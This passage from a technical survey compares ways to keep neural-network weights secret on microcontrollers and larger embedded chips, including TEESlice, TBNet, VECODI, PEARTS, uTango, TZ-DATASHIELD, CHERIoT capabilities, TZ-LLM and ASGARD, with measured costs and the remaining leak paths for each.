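The values passing between the two parts still need protection, or an attacker could use them to work out the slices. TEESlice adds random numbers to each input before it leaves the TEE. Suppose a public layer multiplies its input by 3, the secret input is 5, and the random number is 20. The TEE sends out 25 and gets back 75. It has already calculated that the layer turns 20 into 60, so it subtracts 60 and gets the correct answer, 15. TEESlice does this with whole vectors, wrapping the sums around at a large prime so that the random numbers conceal the input completely. This method works only for linear layers, so the non-linear steps stay inside the TEE.

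With this design, stolen copies were 1.32 times as accurate as under full protection, compared with 3.85 times for the best of the older designs. In a further test with up to 30,000 queries, Li and colleagues found no statistically significant difference from full protection. The TEE did 3.44% of the arithmetic on average, and the protected model's accuracy hardly changed.

These results come from a desktop PC with a graphics processor and Intel's SGX, a TEE for larger processors. On that PC, TEESlice used between 32 and 64 MB of protected memory, more than 100 times the example chip's entire SRAM. It ran about 18 times as fast as running the whole model in the TEE, partly because the graphics processor did the public layers' arithmetic in very little time.

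A microcontroller with a single processor wouldn't get this gain, because both worlds run at the same speed and the TEE must use new random numbers each time. Computing a public layer's effect on those numbers in advance takes as much arithmetic as running the layer on the real input. The maker could have a server do this work, but the device would then have to download and store a new set of results for every classification.

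Separating the secrets before training could still help in a simpler form. Secure code can read Non-secure memory, so the engine could run the public layers itself and keep all the activations in Secure SRAM. It would not need the random numbers, and only the slices would need encryption. On a chip that decrypts weights into SRAM, this could free most of the 76.375 KB that the example model would otherwise use. The engine would have to check the public weights before using them, because an attacker could change them to make the answers reveal more about the slices.

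*TBNet* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) instead limits what leaves the TEE. It splits the model into two parallel branches, one outside the TEE and one inside. After each layer, the outside branch sends its result in, and the inside branch adds it to its own. Only the final answer leaves the TEE, so an attacker can't record the inputs and outputs of individual hidden layers. Training moves much of the model's knowledge into the inside branch, and the owner then removes the less useful channels from both branches. Finally, the owner restores the outside branch to its state before the last round of removals, so that its structure doesn't match that of the inside branch.

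On a ten-class image dataset, a VGG18 network scored 90.72% with TBNet, compared with 91.29% for the original and 69.80% for the outside branch alone. On a harder dataset with 100 classes, an attacker who had all the training data could fine-tune the outside branch to 65.59%, compared with 68.37% for the complete TBNet model. The gap is small, but someone with all the data could also train a competing model without stealing anything.

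Liu and colleagues ran TBNet on a Raspberry Pi 3, which has a phone-class processor and 1 GB of memory. Compared with running the original network entirely in the TEE, TBNet reduced Secure memory use by up to a factor of 2.45 and was up to 1.22 times as fast. A microcontroller would have to hold both branches and run them in turn on one core. This would take less Secure memory than running the original network in the TEE, but perhaps more memory overall.

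Even if a partition leaked nothing, part of the inference engine would remain in the Secure world. Kiri and colleagues object that this is burdensome and makes the trusted computing base (TCB) depend on the application.

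## Inference in a third protected environment

VECODI, which Kiri and colleagues published in June 2026, runs the whole inference engine in the Non-secure world, in an environment called SHANGRI-LA. A small amount of Secure code hides the engine from the operating system and the applications. While the engine is idle, its memory is marked Secure, so Non-secure software can't read it. While the engine runs, its memory is marked Non-secure, but no other software can run on the processor.

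### Five calls

The Secure world offers five functions. Suppose the camera's model owner keeps some layers private and leaves the others public:

1. The factory, or another trusted party, puts the engine, the public layers and the encrypted private layers in Non-secure flash. It then calls Provision, which stores the decryption key, the owner's public key and a hash of the installed code and data in Secure storage.
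2. Authorize sets who may request inferences and how many. The owner signs these settings, and the Secure code checks the signature.
3. Create recomputes the hash and stops if somebody has changed the engine or the model. It marks the engine and the public layers as Secure, does the same with a block of SRAM, and decrypts the private layers into that block.
4. Execute checks the user's signature, the remaining allowance and the request number, which must be higher than the last one. It switches off interrupts, sets up a stack, marks the engine and the model as Non-secure, and calls the engine. When the engine returns, Execute wipes the stack, marks everything as Secure and switches interrupts back on.
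5. Destroy wipes the private layers from SRAM and gives the memory back to the Non-secure world.

| Moment | Engine and public layers | Private layers | Who can read the plain private layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| After Provision or the first Authorize | Non-secure flash | Encrypted, in Non-secure flash | Nobody; the key is in the Secure world |
| After Create | Secure | Decrypted, in Secure SRAM | Secure world |
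| During Execute | Non-secure | Decrypted, in Non-secure SRAM | Engine and Secure world |
| After Execute | Secure | Decrypted, in Secure SRAM | Secure world |
| After Destroy | Non-secure flash | Encrypted copy only | Nobody; the key is in the Secure world |

The Security Attribution Unit (SAU) marks memory as Secure unless one of its regions covers it, in which case Non-secure code may use or call it. Create therefore hides the model by leaving one gap in flash and one in SRAM, with a region on each side of each gap. Three more regions cover entry points, peripherals and chip registers, so the design uses seven of the chip's eight regions. A second model stored elsewhere would need two more, so the camera could not have both models ready at once unless they were next to each other in memory.

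In the published pseudocode, Create computes the hash before it marks the memory as Secure, and it leaves interrupts on. An interrupt handler could change part of the engine after Create has hashed it, so a maker should mark the memory first. The message that the owner signs for Authorize also has no date or counter. If the owner later lowers a limit or replaces a user, an attacker could resend the old message to undo the change.

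Each model also has only one authorised user at a time, which is awkward on a device with an app store. To use the same model, two applications would have to share a signing key or go through a service that signs requests for both.

### Why the weights and the keys stay apart

The example chip has one processor core, so with interrupts off, neither the step counter nor the operating system can run until the engine returns control. By then, the weights are Secure again. The activation memory must also be protected, because it can reveal weights. It has to be in the stack, which Execute wipes, or in the private block. The next program could read intermediate results left anywhere else.

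The engine runs in Non-secure state, so the hardware blocks it from reading Secure memory. If a malformed image triggers a bug in the engine, the attacker may get the weights but not the device's keys or control over its updates. A level 2 partition in Trusted Firmware-M gives the maker similar protection, but the engine then runs as Secure code, and the maker relies on the partition manager to confine it.

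The owner of the weights gains less, because the engine still has to read them. Kiri and colleagues make the owner responsible for ensuring that the engine doesn't leak the model. The application developer may even be worse off. SHANGRI-LA can read and write all Non-secure memory, so a careless or hostile model supplier could read the step counter's login token.

### A signed proof of inference

Attestation shows which software a device loaded. A proof of execution also shows that a particular function ran from start to finish and produced a particular result. *Poisoning Prevention in Federated Learning and Differential Privacy* (Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2024) describes the basic exchange. A verifier sends the device a fresh random challenge and asks it to run a function. Trusted code on the device runs the function, then signs the challenge, the function's code and the output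 together.

VECODI uses the request number *u* instead of a random challenge. After an inference, the Secure world can produce:

proof = Sign(device key; engine, *u*, model, settings, answer, owner's public key)

A verifier who knows the device's public key can check that this device ran this engine on this model and got this answer. The verifier also needs the current value of *u* from a trusted source, such as the model's owner, or an old proof could pass as new. An attacker who resets the device during an inference gets no proof, because the Secure world signs only after the engine finishes.

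The verifier doesn't need the image. The engine reads the camera directly and classifies what it reads in the same run, so the proof covers the capture of the image without revealing it. This suits a camera worn in someone's home. But the proof can't show that the scene was real, because a photograph held in front of the lens would also produce a valid proof. The proof also depends on the engine having no exploitable bugs. If an attacker can hijack the engine during a run, the Secure world will sign a false answer.

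### What the tests measured

Kiri and colleagues built VECODI on a NUCLEO-L552ZE-Q, a development board with the chip used as the example here. VECODI needed 1,523 lines of Secure code, compared with 34,865 for a baseline that runs the engine in the Secure world. VECODI's Secure code stays the same when the owner changes the engine or the camera driver.

Both counts leave out Trusted Firmware-M, on which VECODI runs. *uTango* (Oliveira, Gomes and Pinto, 2021) reports about 33,000 lines for the then-current version for this board. Adding that to both counts gives about 34,500 lines with VECODI, against 67,900, so VECODI roughly halves the Secure code rather than removing 96% of it. In either design, the engine is part of the trusted computing base (TCB) for the weights.

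An inference took 1,161.76 milliseconds with VECODI and 1,160.93 without it, a difference of 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07%. In a fuller test with images arriving from a camera, ten inferences averaged 1,428.42 milliseconds with VECODI and 1,427.57 without it.

Kiri and colleagues ran the baseline in Non-secure memory, however, because the decrypted model needed 76.375 KB of SRAM and they had reserved only 64 KB for the Secure world. The 0.83 milliseconds is therefore the time taken to change the markings, prepare and wipe the stack, and update records. It doesn't show whether VECODI is faster or slower than a Secure partition. The 64 KB limit was a configuration choice. Costa and colleagues gave the Secure world of a similar chip enough SRAM for a whole network.

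The other calls take much longer than 0.83 milliseconds. Authorize took 457.03 milliseconds, Create 76.57 and Destroy 2.64, and signing a proof added 230.38 to each inference. A session of ten inferences with proofs therefore costs, per inference:

1,161.76 + 230.38 + (457.03 + 76.57 + 2.64) ÷ 10 = 1,445.76 milliseconds

| Inferences per session | Without proofs | Increase | With proofs | Increase |
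|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,698.00 ms | 46.3% | 1,928.38 ms | 66.1% |
| 10 | 1,215.38 ms | 4.7% | 1,445.76 ms | 24.5% |
| 100 | 1,167.12 ms | 0.5% | 1,397.50 ms | 20.4% |

The increases are relative to the unprotected time of 1,160.93 milliseconds. Any design that signs its answers would also add the 230.38 milliseconds, so for long sessions most of the increase comes from the proofs rather than from SHANGRI-LA.

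Execute checks the user's signature on every request, but Kiri and colleagues don't time this check separately. Authorize does little besides checking a signature, which suggests that each check takes a few hundred milliseconds. Their baseline also authenticates requests, so the check is either a large part of both inference times or missing from both.

Kiri and colleagues describe how to use shared secret keys, which would be much faster than public-key signatures. But anyone who can check a proof with a shared key can also forge one, so outsiders would have to ask the model's owner to check proofs for them.

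### A second without interrupts

While the engine runs, the camera does not respond to its radio, sensors or clock. This lasts more than a second if the signature check is a small part of the total. A step counter that samples an accelerometer 50 times a second would miss about 58 samples per classification unless the sensor stores them. The Bluetooth radio could also lose its connection.

The operating system's clock also falls behind. Many small operating systems keep time by counting regular timer interrupts, called ticks. As Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and colleagues (2026) explain in *Resolving Conflicts Between RTOS Timekeeping and Uninterruptable Trusted Computing*, the processor can remember only one waiting tick and loses the rest. If ticks come every *T* milliseconds, and interrupts go off for *A* milliseconds starting φ milliseconds after the last tick, then:

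lost ticks = max(0, ⌊(φ + *A*) ÷ *T*⌋ − 1)

The clock ticks once per millisecond and interrupts are off for 1,160 milliseconds, so it loses about 1.16 seconds per classification. The clock in a camera that classifies one image a minute would be 28 minutes slow after a day.

Joia Neto and colleagues measured such losses on Cortex-M33 hardware. Installing a 128 KB update without interruption made the clock lose 2.9 seconds. They also simulated the effect on a motor whose controller runs every 20 milliseconds. A single 19-millisecond pause made the controller miss a scheduled run, and the motor's position was off by up to 3.2 degrees.

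The proposed remedy is a Secure interrupt handler that counts the ticks. Before the operating system resumes, the Secure code corrects the system's clock and wakes any tasks that are due. Handling each tick takes about 120 cycles on FreeRTOS, or about 1.3 milliseconds in total over a 1,160-millisecond inference at 110 MHz. VECODI could let this one handler interrupt the engine without exposing the weights, since the handler is Secure code. This would correct the clock but would not prevent the missed samples or the dropped connection.

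The engine could instead return after every layer, but each new call to Execute needs its own signed request and counts towards the limit. Kiri and colleagues suggest borrowing from *ASAP* (2022), which lets selected, trusted interrupt handlers run during a proved execution. With VECODI, these handlers would run while the weights were readable. If the radio driver were one of them, it would become part of the TCB for the weights.

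*Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2025) presents PEARTS, a system that allows ordinary interrupts on the same chip. When an interrupt arrives, Secure code marks the interrupted task's memory as Secure, runs the Non-secure handler, and then reverses the marking. This adds about 120 cycles before the handler runs and 85 after it. At 1,000 interrupts a second, these steps would take about 2 milliseconds of a 1,160-millisecond inference. The test programs ran 10.6–19.8% slower overall, but each further 1,000 interrupts a second added only about 0.1%.

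However, if other software accesses the protected memory, PEARTS records the access for the verifier and then allows it, in case a time-critical task depends on it. The verifier can then tell whether a result is trustworthy, but the step counter could still read the weights. A version for private models would have to refuse the access, which seems workable because no other task has a legitimate reason to read the weights.

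### Where the weights could still escape

The most serious gap is code that the hash does not cover. Kiri and colleagues list the reuse of existing Non-secure code as an advantage of SHANGRI-LA. Suppose the engine saves flash by calling the operating system's routine for copying memory. An attacker who controls the operating system can replace that routine with one that also copies the private layers to an unprotected part of SRAM. The engine calls the routine during Execute, when the weights are Non-secure. The answer is still correct, the engine's hash still matches, and the Secure world signs a valid proof.

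Elsewhere, Kiri and colleagues describe the engine as a self-contained program that includes its camera driver and its neural-network library. A program built this way avoids the attack. But their appendix on limitations covers batches of inferences, interrupts and the choice of cryptography, not the risk of calling outside code. A maker has to ensure that the engine is built to call no outside code, and accept some duplicated code as a result. PEARTS enforces this with a special linker configuration, and gives the protected task its own memory allocator.

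An attacker could also program a direct memory access (DMA) unit to copy the private block while the engine runs, because switching off interrupts stops other software but not a transfer that is already set up. Kiri and colleagues assume hardware that can restrict DMA. They argue that it protects the model while the engine is idle and its memory is Secure, but they don't argue this for when the memory is Non-secure. PEARTS prevents Non-secure software from controlling DMA during the whole execution and makes it request each transfer from the Secure world. VECODI would need a similar rule.

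A reset can also expose the weights. SRAM may keep its contents through a restart, but the SAU returns to its usual settings, which make the private block ordinary Non-secure memory. Kiri and colleagues propose that the Secure world either wipe all Non-secure SRAM at start-up or look for unfinished runs and wipe what they left. Wiping everything is simpler and also covers a reset while the engine is idle. At the speed of Destroy, clearing 192 KB would take about 13 milliseconds.

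By design, anyone can read the public layers from flash before Create or after Destroy. In the test, only the last three layers were private, making up 38.625 KB of the model's 76.375 KB. Attacks on partitioned models suggest that the exposed half would help a thief a great deal. VECODI can also treat the whole model as private. Create took steadily longer as the private part grew, and would take about 138 milliseconds for the whole model. Memory is the harder limit, because the example camera has only about 52 KB of spare SRAM, which is enough for the three layers but not for the whole model.

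Kiri and colleagues tried to read the private block and overwrite the engine from Non-secure code, and the hardware blocked both attempts. The Secure world also rejected a repeated request, a request beyond the limit and a forged model identity. The researchers ran one test for each kind of attack, and none involved DMA, a reset or a replaced library routine.

### Other ways to get more than two compartments

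uTango also changes memory markings over time, but for every program on the device. Kong, Park and colleagues (2025), in *TZ-DATASHIELD*, instead use a compiler to build compartments around chosen data inside the Secure world.

| Design | Where the engine runs | Secure code besides the engine | Interrupts during inference | Can the engine read the application's data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VECODI | Non-secure memory, marked Secure when idle | 1,523 lines plus Trusted Firmware-M | Off | Yes |
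| uTango | A Non-secure world of its own | 2,677 lines | Wait for the right world's turn | No |
| TZ-DATASHIELD | Secure world, with added checks | About 1,200 lines | A Secure dispatcher passes them on | No |

uTango could run the operating system, the step counter and the engine in separate Non-secure worlds. A small Secure kernel runs the worlds in turn. At each switch, it marks the next world's memory as Non-secure and all other worlds' memory as Secure. The weights are therefore Secure whenever another program runs, even if the engine is halfway through an image. Non-secure software must request DMA from the kernel.

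Oliveira and colleagues measured a switch at 215 cycles, or about 2 microseconds at 110 MHz, on a different Arm board with the kernel in especially fast memory. The kernel takes up 4.3 KB.

Waiting is the greater drawback, because the worlds take equal turns. With three busy worlds, a 1.16-second classification would take about 3.5 seconds. An interrupt for a world that isn't running waits until that world's next turn. With three worlds and 10-millisecond turns, that wait is up to about 20 milliseconds, far shorter than VECODI's pause. Oliveira and colleagues planned a version with priorities to shorten the wait.

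uTango's worlds share no memory and exchange 12-byte messages, so the step counter would need 256 messages to send the engine a 3,072-byte image. Giving the engine's world the camera would be simpler. The maker would also have to add encrypted storage, usage limits and proofs, which VECODI has and uTango lacks.

In TZ-DATASHIELD, a developer marks a variable as confidential, and the compiler finds all the code that reads it or handles anything computed from it. The compiler puts that code in a compartment in the Secure world. It also adds a check before each memory access or jump whose target it can't determine in advance, so that a bug in one compartment can't expose another's data. This avoids the limit on the number of regions in a memory protection unit, but the compiler becomes part of the TCB.

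On twelve small programs, including a door lock, sensor readers and a USB device, this protection added 14.7% to the running time on average. Without the additional checks on shared data and peripherals, it added 7.6%. None of the programs ran a neural network, which would be a much harder case. Every layer's output depends on the weights, so marking the weights as confidential would put most of the engine's arithmetic inside the compartment. An engine also reads memory constantly. Kong and colleagues measured an average of 0.72 microseconds per address check, so the checks for ten million reads would take more than seven seconds.

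The method also needs the source code, which an outside model supplier may not want to share, and it does not cover attacks through DMA. It seems better suited to small secrets that little code accesses, such as the key that decrypts the model.

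## Capability hardware for microcontrollers

TZ-DATASHIELD's address checks are slow because software performs them. A processor can check every memory access itself if it uses capabilities, which are pointers that carry their own limits. CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions), a design from the University of Cambridge, adds capabilities to ordinary processors. CHERIoT, which began at Microsoft, adapts CHERI to microcontrollers. On a CHERIoT chip, the step counter can't read the weights because it has no capability that covers them and no way to make one.

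### Pointers with limits

An ordinary pointer on a microcontroller is a 32-bit address. *CHERIoT* (Amar, Chisnall and colleagues, 2023) describes a 64-bit version, called a capability, that also contains bounds, which set where the accessible memory starts and ends, and permissions such as read, write and execute. An additional tag bit marks those 64 bits as a genuine capability.

A program can make new capabilities only from those it already has. It can narrow the bounds or remove permissions, but no instruction reverses either change or sets a tag that is off. Writing ordinary data over part of a capability clears its tag. If a program tries to use an untagged capability or access memory outside a capability's bounds, the processor raises a fault before the access takes place.

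The weight-stealing loop starts by turning the number 0x0803A000 into a pointer. On capability hardware, the result has the right address but no tag, so the first read faults. The step counter could instead increase the address in a valid pointer to its own data until it reached the weights, but that address would be outside the pointer's bounds.

To save space, the format stores exact bounds only for objects of up to 511 bytes. Larger objects have to start and end on aligned addresses, which wastes little memory. One capability could cover the example engine and its weights, which are adjacent in flash, with 128 bytes of padding, compared with 11.625 KB under the Armv7-M region rules.

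### One call between compartments

CHERIoT has no MPU or privileged mode. *CHERIoT RTOS* (Amar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an operating system that relies on capabilities alone. It divides the software into compartments, each with its own code and data. At start-up, a loader gives each compartment capabilities to its own memory and an import table listing everything outside the compartment that it may use. The number of compartments is limited only by the available memory, not by a fixed number of regions.

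On the camera, the step counter would have one compartment, and the engine and weights another. To classify its 3,072-byte image, the step counter would make a call like this:

1. It makes a capability that covers only the image, and removes the permission to write.
2. It calls the switcher, a small routine that moves between compartments, and passes it a sealed capability from the import table. A program can store or pass on a sealed capability but can't use or change it. Only the switcher can unseal this one.
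3. The switcher unseals it and finds the entry point for `classify`. It saves the return address where no compartment can reach it, clears the registers that don't hold arguments, and wipes the unused part of the stack for the engine to use.
4. The engine checks the image's capability, copies the image and classifies it.
5. The switcher wipes the stack that the engine used, clears every register except those holding the answer, and returns to the step counter.

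Unlike on TrustZone-M, a missing address check doesn't allow a confused deputy attack, because the engine reads the image through the step counter's capability and the processor enforces the step counter's limits. The engine should still check the capability, because a bad one would cause a fault partway through its work. The check takes 44 cycles.

Unlike VECODI, capabilities also protect the application from the model's supplier. The engine can read the image but nothing else that belongs to the step counter. If the step counter passes a structure that contains pointers, it can make everything reachable through them read-only as well.

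The step counter can also lend the image for one call only. It removes the capability's "global" permission, and the processor then allows the capability to be stored only on the stack. The switcher wipes the stack when the call ends, so the engine can't keep a copy of the pointer, but it can still keep a copy of the image.

### Reusing the activation memory

On CHERIoT, unlike in the usual TrustZone-M set-up, the engine could request 100 KB for its activations when a classification starts and free it afterwards, so that other applications could use the memory between classifications. This is safe only if old pointers to that memory no longer work.

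CHERIoT keeps one revocation bit for every eight bytes of heap memory. When the engine frees its block, the memory allocator sets the block's bits and wipes its contents. Whenever a program loads a capability from memory, the processor checks the bit for the address the capability points to and clears the capability's tag if that bit is set. A hardware unit called the revoker also sweeps through memory and clears the tags of all capabilities that point to freed memory. After a full sweep, the allocator can safely give the block to another program.

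The revocation bits add 1.56% to the memory they cover, or about 1.6 KB for the activations. Amar and colleagues estimate that sweeping 1 MB takes about 1.5 milliseconds on a 250 MHz chip. The example camera has a quarter of that memory and a slower clock, so a sweep would probably take about a millisecond.

### Auditing the firmware before it ships

At start-up, a compartment's import table is the only place that can contain capabilities to memory outside the compartment. The program that assembles the firmware, the linker, writes all the import tables into a report. The maker can then check the report automatically against a set of rules, without having every supplier's source code. Amar and colleagues give a rule that allows only one compartment to call the network. Adapted to the camera, it could read:

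```
count(data.compartment.compartments_calling("model")) == 1
```

Other rules could confirm that no other compartment can access the weights, and that only trusted drivers can program the flash controller or a DMA unit. The model's owner could also require that the engine cannot access the radio, so a backdoor in the engine could not transmit the weights directly. The maker and the owner could each run their own rules and sign the firmware only if it passes.

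The report describes the firmware at start-up, so it can't show that the running engine will never give other code a pointer to its weights or include weights in its answers. The developer also has to put the model in a compartment rather than one of CHERIoT's shared libraries, which are not security boundaries, as CHERIoT Platform's *Why does CHERIoT have compartments and libraries?* (2026) explains. Library code runs with the caller's permissions and on the caller's stack, where it could leave weights behind.

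Auditing also fits poorly with an app store, because each new application would require new firmware, another audit and new signatures. The set of compartments is fixed when the maker builds the firmware, and in 2025 the operating system could not load new machine code later. A more practical option is to ship an interpreter in its own compartment and let users download scripts for it. A script can use only what that compartment's import table allows. Amar and colleagues tested this arrangement in 2023 with a device that downloaded a JavaScript program and ran it in a separate compartment.

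### What the weights still depend on

The operating system's TCB has four parts. Each has limited powers, except for the loader, which can access everything but runs only at start-up.

| Part | Size | What an attacker who controlled it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Loader | 1,900 lines | Anything, during start-up |
| Switcher | About 355 instructions | Read the weights and other compartments' data |
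| Memory allocator | 3,100 lines | Read the activations, and any weights decrypted into shared memory |
| Scheduler | 1,600 lines | Stop the classifier from running |

If the weights stay in flash, their secrecy depends on the loader, the switcher and the engine, but not on the allocator. All four together have fewer lines of code than the core of Tock's kernel, which has roughly 12,000. The compiler that builds the step counter is not in the trusted computing base, because the hardware confines any instructions the compiler produces.

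Capabilities also protect the weights from some bugs in the engine. The compiler gives each array its own bounds, so if a malformed image makes the engine read past the end of its input buffer, the processor raises a fault before the engine reaches the weights. The system can then restart only the model's compartment. In a test, Amar and colleagues crashed a device's network software this way, and it restarted in 0.27 seconds. An attacker could still disable the classifier by triggering the fault repeatedly, and bounds do not prevent logic errors.

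Amar and colleagues exclude physical attacks and assume that the hardware has no side channels. A thief who copies an external flash chip or glitches the start-up bypasses the capability checks, so the camera would still need encrypted storage and secure boot. It would also need a closed debug port. According to CHERI Alliance's *CHERIoT* (2026), a certification record for the Ibex version of the processor, debug mode skips the capability checks, so makers are expected to disable it permanently in finished products.

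The same record reports two formal verification projects. One showed that the processor matches its specification, and the other showed that no program can break the capability rules, except that versions with a cache may leak secrets through timing. In 2025, the proofs for the operating system were still in progress.

### Chip area, memory and speed

Amar and colleagues added capabilities to Ibex, a very small RISC-V processor, and compared the result with an Ibex that had a 16-entry PMP, the usual RISC-V memory protection.

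| Version of Ibex | Logic gates | Estimated power at 300 MHz |
|---|---|---|
| No memory protection | 26,988 | 1.44 mW |
| 16-entry PMP | 55,905 | 2.16 mW |
| Capabilities and revocation checks | 58,431 | 2.58 mW |
| The same, with hardware revoker | 61,422 | 2.73 mW |

The full CHERI version of the processor has just under 10% more gates than the version with PMP. The extra area hardly matters because the processor is only a small part of a chip. According to van der Maas (2025) in *Sonata*, CHERI takes up 1% of the chip's area and PMP takes up 0.6%. The power figures come from a model made before any chip existed, and Amar and colleagues thought the real difference in power was smaller.

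The basic operating system needs 25.9 KB for code and 3.7 KB for data, and each further compartment adds 83 bytes. The camera would have to run its code directly from flash because it has only 256 KB of SRAM. If it copied everything there, the engine, weights and activations alone would need about 280 KB.

The main drawback is slower execution. Amar and colleagues measured an overhead of 20.65% for Ibex on CoreMark, a standard processor test. At that rate, a 1.16-second classification would take 0.24 seconds longer, far more than the 0.83 milliseconds that VECODI added. The actual slowdown may be smaller, because much of the overhead comes from loading pointers, which takes two memory accesses on Ibex, and a neural network mostly loads numbers. A larger processor with a wider memory connection had an overhead of 5.73% in the 2023 tests. Neither paper reports measurements for a neural network.

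Calls between compartments are fast. An empty call takes 209 cycles, and one that uses 256 bytes of stack takes 452, or about 4 microseconds at 110 MHz. The radio can also interrupt a classification at any time, because the weights remain protected while other code runs. Interrupts took an average of 1,028 cycles, or about 9 microseconds, to reach the waiting program.

### From specification to silicon

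A device maker can't add capabilities to a chip it already uses, and CHERIoT chips have only just appeared. The CHERIoT project published version 1.0 of its specification in November 2025. CHERIoT Platform's *CHERIoT 1.0 Released!* reported that SCI Semiconductor was waiting for its first ICENI chips and planned mass production for 2026. In March 2026, CHERIoT Platform published an announcement by a co-founder of SCI Semiconductor that showed an ICENI chip on a development board. It was the first CHERIoT chip and ran at up to 250 MHz.

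In September, *SCI Semiconductor Raises £5M* (Today's Startup News, 2026) reported that the company had over £2 million in orders and would use the new money to increase production, but it named no finished product containing the company's chip. In November, *SCI Semiconductor* (Hackett, 2026) still described the company as developing its ICENI range. The company's fact sheet (SCI Semiconductor, 2026) lists infrastructure, industrial automation, aerospace, medicine and cars as uses for the chip, but not consumer wearables.

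Developers also have to recompile their software, though they may not have to rewrite much of it. Van der Maas counted 147,000 lines of existing network code that ran unmodified, with 6,000 lines of new code around it. A supplier who delivers the engine only as machine code would have to produce a CHERIoT version, and perhaps another for CHERIoT 2.0, which the project intends to keep only source-compatible. The CHERI Alliance describes the C and C++ compiler as well tested, but the Rust compiler as at an early stage. Hardware floating-point support is still only planned, so CHERIoT currently suits quantised models best.

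### Google's plans for Coral NPU

Google has proposed using capabilities to protect models on wearables. In the October 2025 announcement of Coral NPU, Rutledge wrote that the architecture was "being designed to support emerging technologies like CHERI". Google hoped this support would make it possible to isolate sensitive models and personal data in a hardware-enforced sandbox, but Rutledge did not describe it as a feature of the released design.

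A month later, Vijayaraghavan, one of Coral NPU's core contributors, outlined a low-cost TEE based on CHERIoT in *Rigorous Hardware-Software Codesign for Secure Compartmentalization on Embedded Devices* (2025). The processor, operating system, loader and updater would all come with formal proofs. Only data leaving the chip would then need encryption.

Google's published work since then has focused on performance. The *Platform roadmap*, updated in October 2026, lists vector and matrix units and a compiler, but not CHERI. The *Coral NPU datasheet* includes no capability instructions either. The project's news page, updated in November 2026, lists new development boards and chips from Google's partner Synaptics but doesn't mention CHERI. Google may be working on CHERI support privately, but a maker who uses the published design has to isolate the model in some other way.

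## Hypervisors and enclaves on larger embedded devices

Suppose the maker also sells a larger camera that runs Linux on a phone-class chip. One such chip, Rockchip's RK3588, has eight processor cores and a neural processing unit (NPU), an accelerator for neural-network arithmetic that fetches weights directly from memory. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used a board with this chip and 16 GB of memory, about 65,000 times the SRAM of the example microcontroller.

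On this chip, Linux gives each application its own page tables, which translate the application's addresses in blocks of 4 KB. The example classifier's weights would fill 20 of these blocks, and Linux would leave them out of the step counter's tables. But Linux controls the tables, so an attacker who takes over Linux can still read the weights.

A hypervisor, a program that runs several operating systems in separate virtual machines, can keep Linux out of part of memory by using a second set of page tables. Linux's tables convert an application's address into what Linux treats as a physical address, and the hypervisor's tables convert that into the real one. If the hypervisor leaves some memory out of its tables for Linux, Linux cannot reach that memory by changing its own tables.

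| Limit on the example microcontroller | Main cause | On the larger device |
|---|---|---|
| Only eight regions for dividing memory | Missing hardware | Page tables with 4 KB blocks |
| Operating system controls all Non-secure memory | Missing hardware | Hypervisor can withhold memory |
| DMA can bypass the processor's memory checks | Missing hardware | Page tables for devices |
| VECODI's engine holds up the radio and sensors | Single core | Other cores keep working |
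| Protected model takes up much of the memory | Scarce memory | Small models fit easily, but large language models do not |

The extra cores also remove a protection by letting other code run during an inference. With eight cores, the step counter could read VECODI's weights from another core while the model runs, so a larger device must keep the weights isolated even while hostile code is running.

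### A trusted application in TrustZone

TrustZone for Cortex-A, Arm's phone-class processor family, also has a Secure and a Non-secure world. The Secure world has its own small operating system, which runs programs called trusted applications. Linux calls them through the secure monitor, the most privileged software on the chip, whereas TrustZone-M lets an application call a Secure function directly.

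A memory controller protects up to eight continuous regions of physical memory. Makers usually reserve these at start-up and keep them small. Yang and colleagues had at most 16 MB on their Raspberry Pi, which is ample for the example classifier. *Memory-Efficient and Secure DNN Inference on TrustZone-enabled Consumer IoT Devices* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes running three lightweight networks on the same type of board. The implementation changed 32 lines in the trusted operating system and used two libraries totalling 3,365 lines.

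Memory is again a problem with large language models. The largest model in the TZ-LLM tests needed about 8 GB for its weights, half the board's memory. Reserving that much permanently would leave too little for other applications, but loading and decrypting the model for each request added up to 11.6 seconds. TZ-LLM therefore takes memory from Linux as needed and prepares the next layers' weights while computing the current layers. The trusted operating system checks each address that Linux supplies, since a hostile Linux could supply any address.

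This design keeps out Linux, its applications and the other trusted applications. The model's owner has to trust the secure monitor, the trusted operating system (about 17,000 lines), the inference engine and an NPU driver. The full Linux driver, with everything it depends on, exceeds 60,000 lines, and restarting it at each switch between worlds would take 32 milliseconds. TZ-LLM leaves scheduling and power management to that driver and adds about 1,000 lines of Secure code that only run protected jobs. When such a job's turn comes, the Secure driver does the following:

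1. It blocks Linux from the NPU's control registers and redirects the NPU's interrupts to the Secure world.
2. It waits for any job that Linux has already started to finish.
3. It gives the NPU access to the protected memory and starts the job.
4. It returns the NPU to Linux when the job ends.

If the third step came before the second, a job started by Linux could copy the weights out. The driver also numbers its jobs so that Linux cannot repeat or reorder them.

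Without the NPU, the largest model took 164 seconds to process a prompt of 512 tokens (words or parts of words). The NPU made this step 12.5 times as fast. Compared with an unprotected system that also loaded its weights from storage, TZ-LLM took 5.2–28.3% longer on average to produce the first token and generated later tokens 1.3–4.9% more slowly. An unprotected model that stayed in memory had a much larger advantage over TZ-LLM with short prompts, because its weights were already loaded.

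The main obstacle for an outside model owner is getting into the Secure world. The engineering company Linaro points out that a device has only one Secure world, which the platform's vendor typically owns. As on a microcontroller, vendors have reason to keep large programs out of it. TZ-LLM reduces the risk of admitting them by running both the engine and the NPU driver without privileges.

### A protected virtual machine

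*ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) avoids the Secure world by putting the model in a virtual machine that Linux cannot read. Researchers often call such a protected area an enclave. ASGARD extends pKVM, the hypervisor that Android uses for protected virtual machines. A large, untrusted part of pKVM inside Linux allocates memory to each virtual machine, while a small, trusted part enforces the boundaries and wipes any memory that Linux takes back.

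For the larger camera, deployment would go as follows:

1. Secure boot starts the trusted part of the hypervisor, which takes control of the page tables before any untrusted software runs.
2. Linux loads the virtual machine's image, which starts only if the model's owner has signed it.
3. The virtual machine identifies itself to the owner's server through attestation and receives the model over an encrypted connection. It stores an encrypted copy for later starts.
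4. The virtual machine asks the hypervisor for the NPU.
5. The step counter sends an image and receives a label, without the confidence scores that would help someone copy the model.

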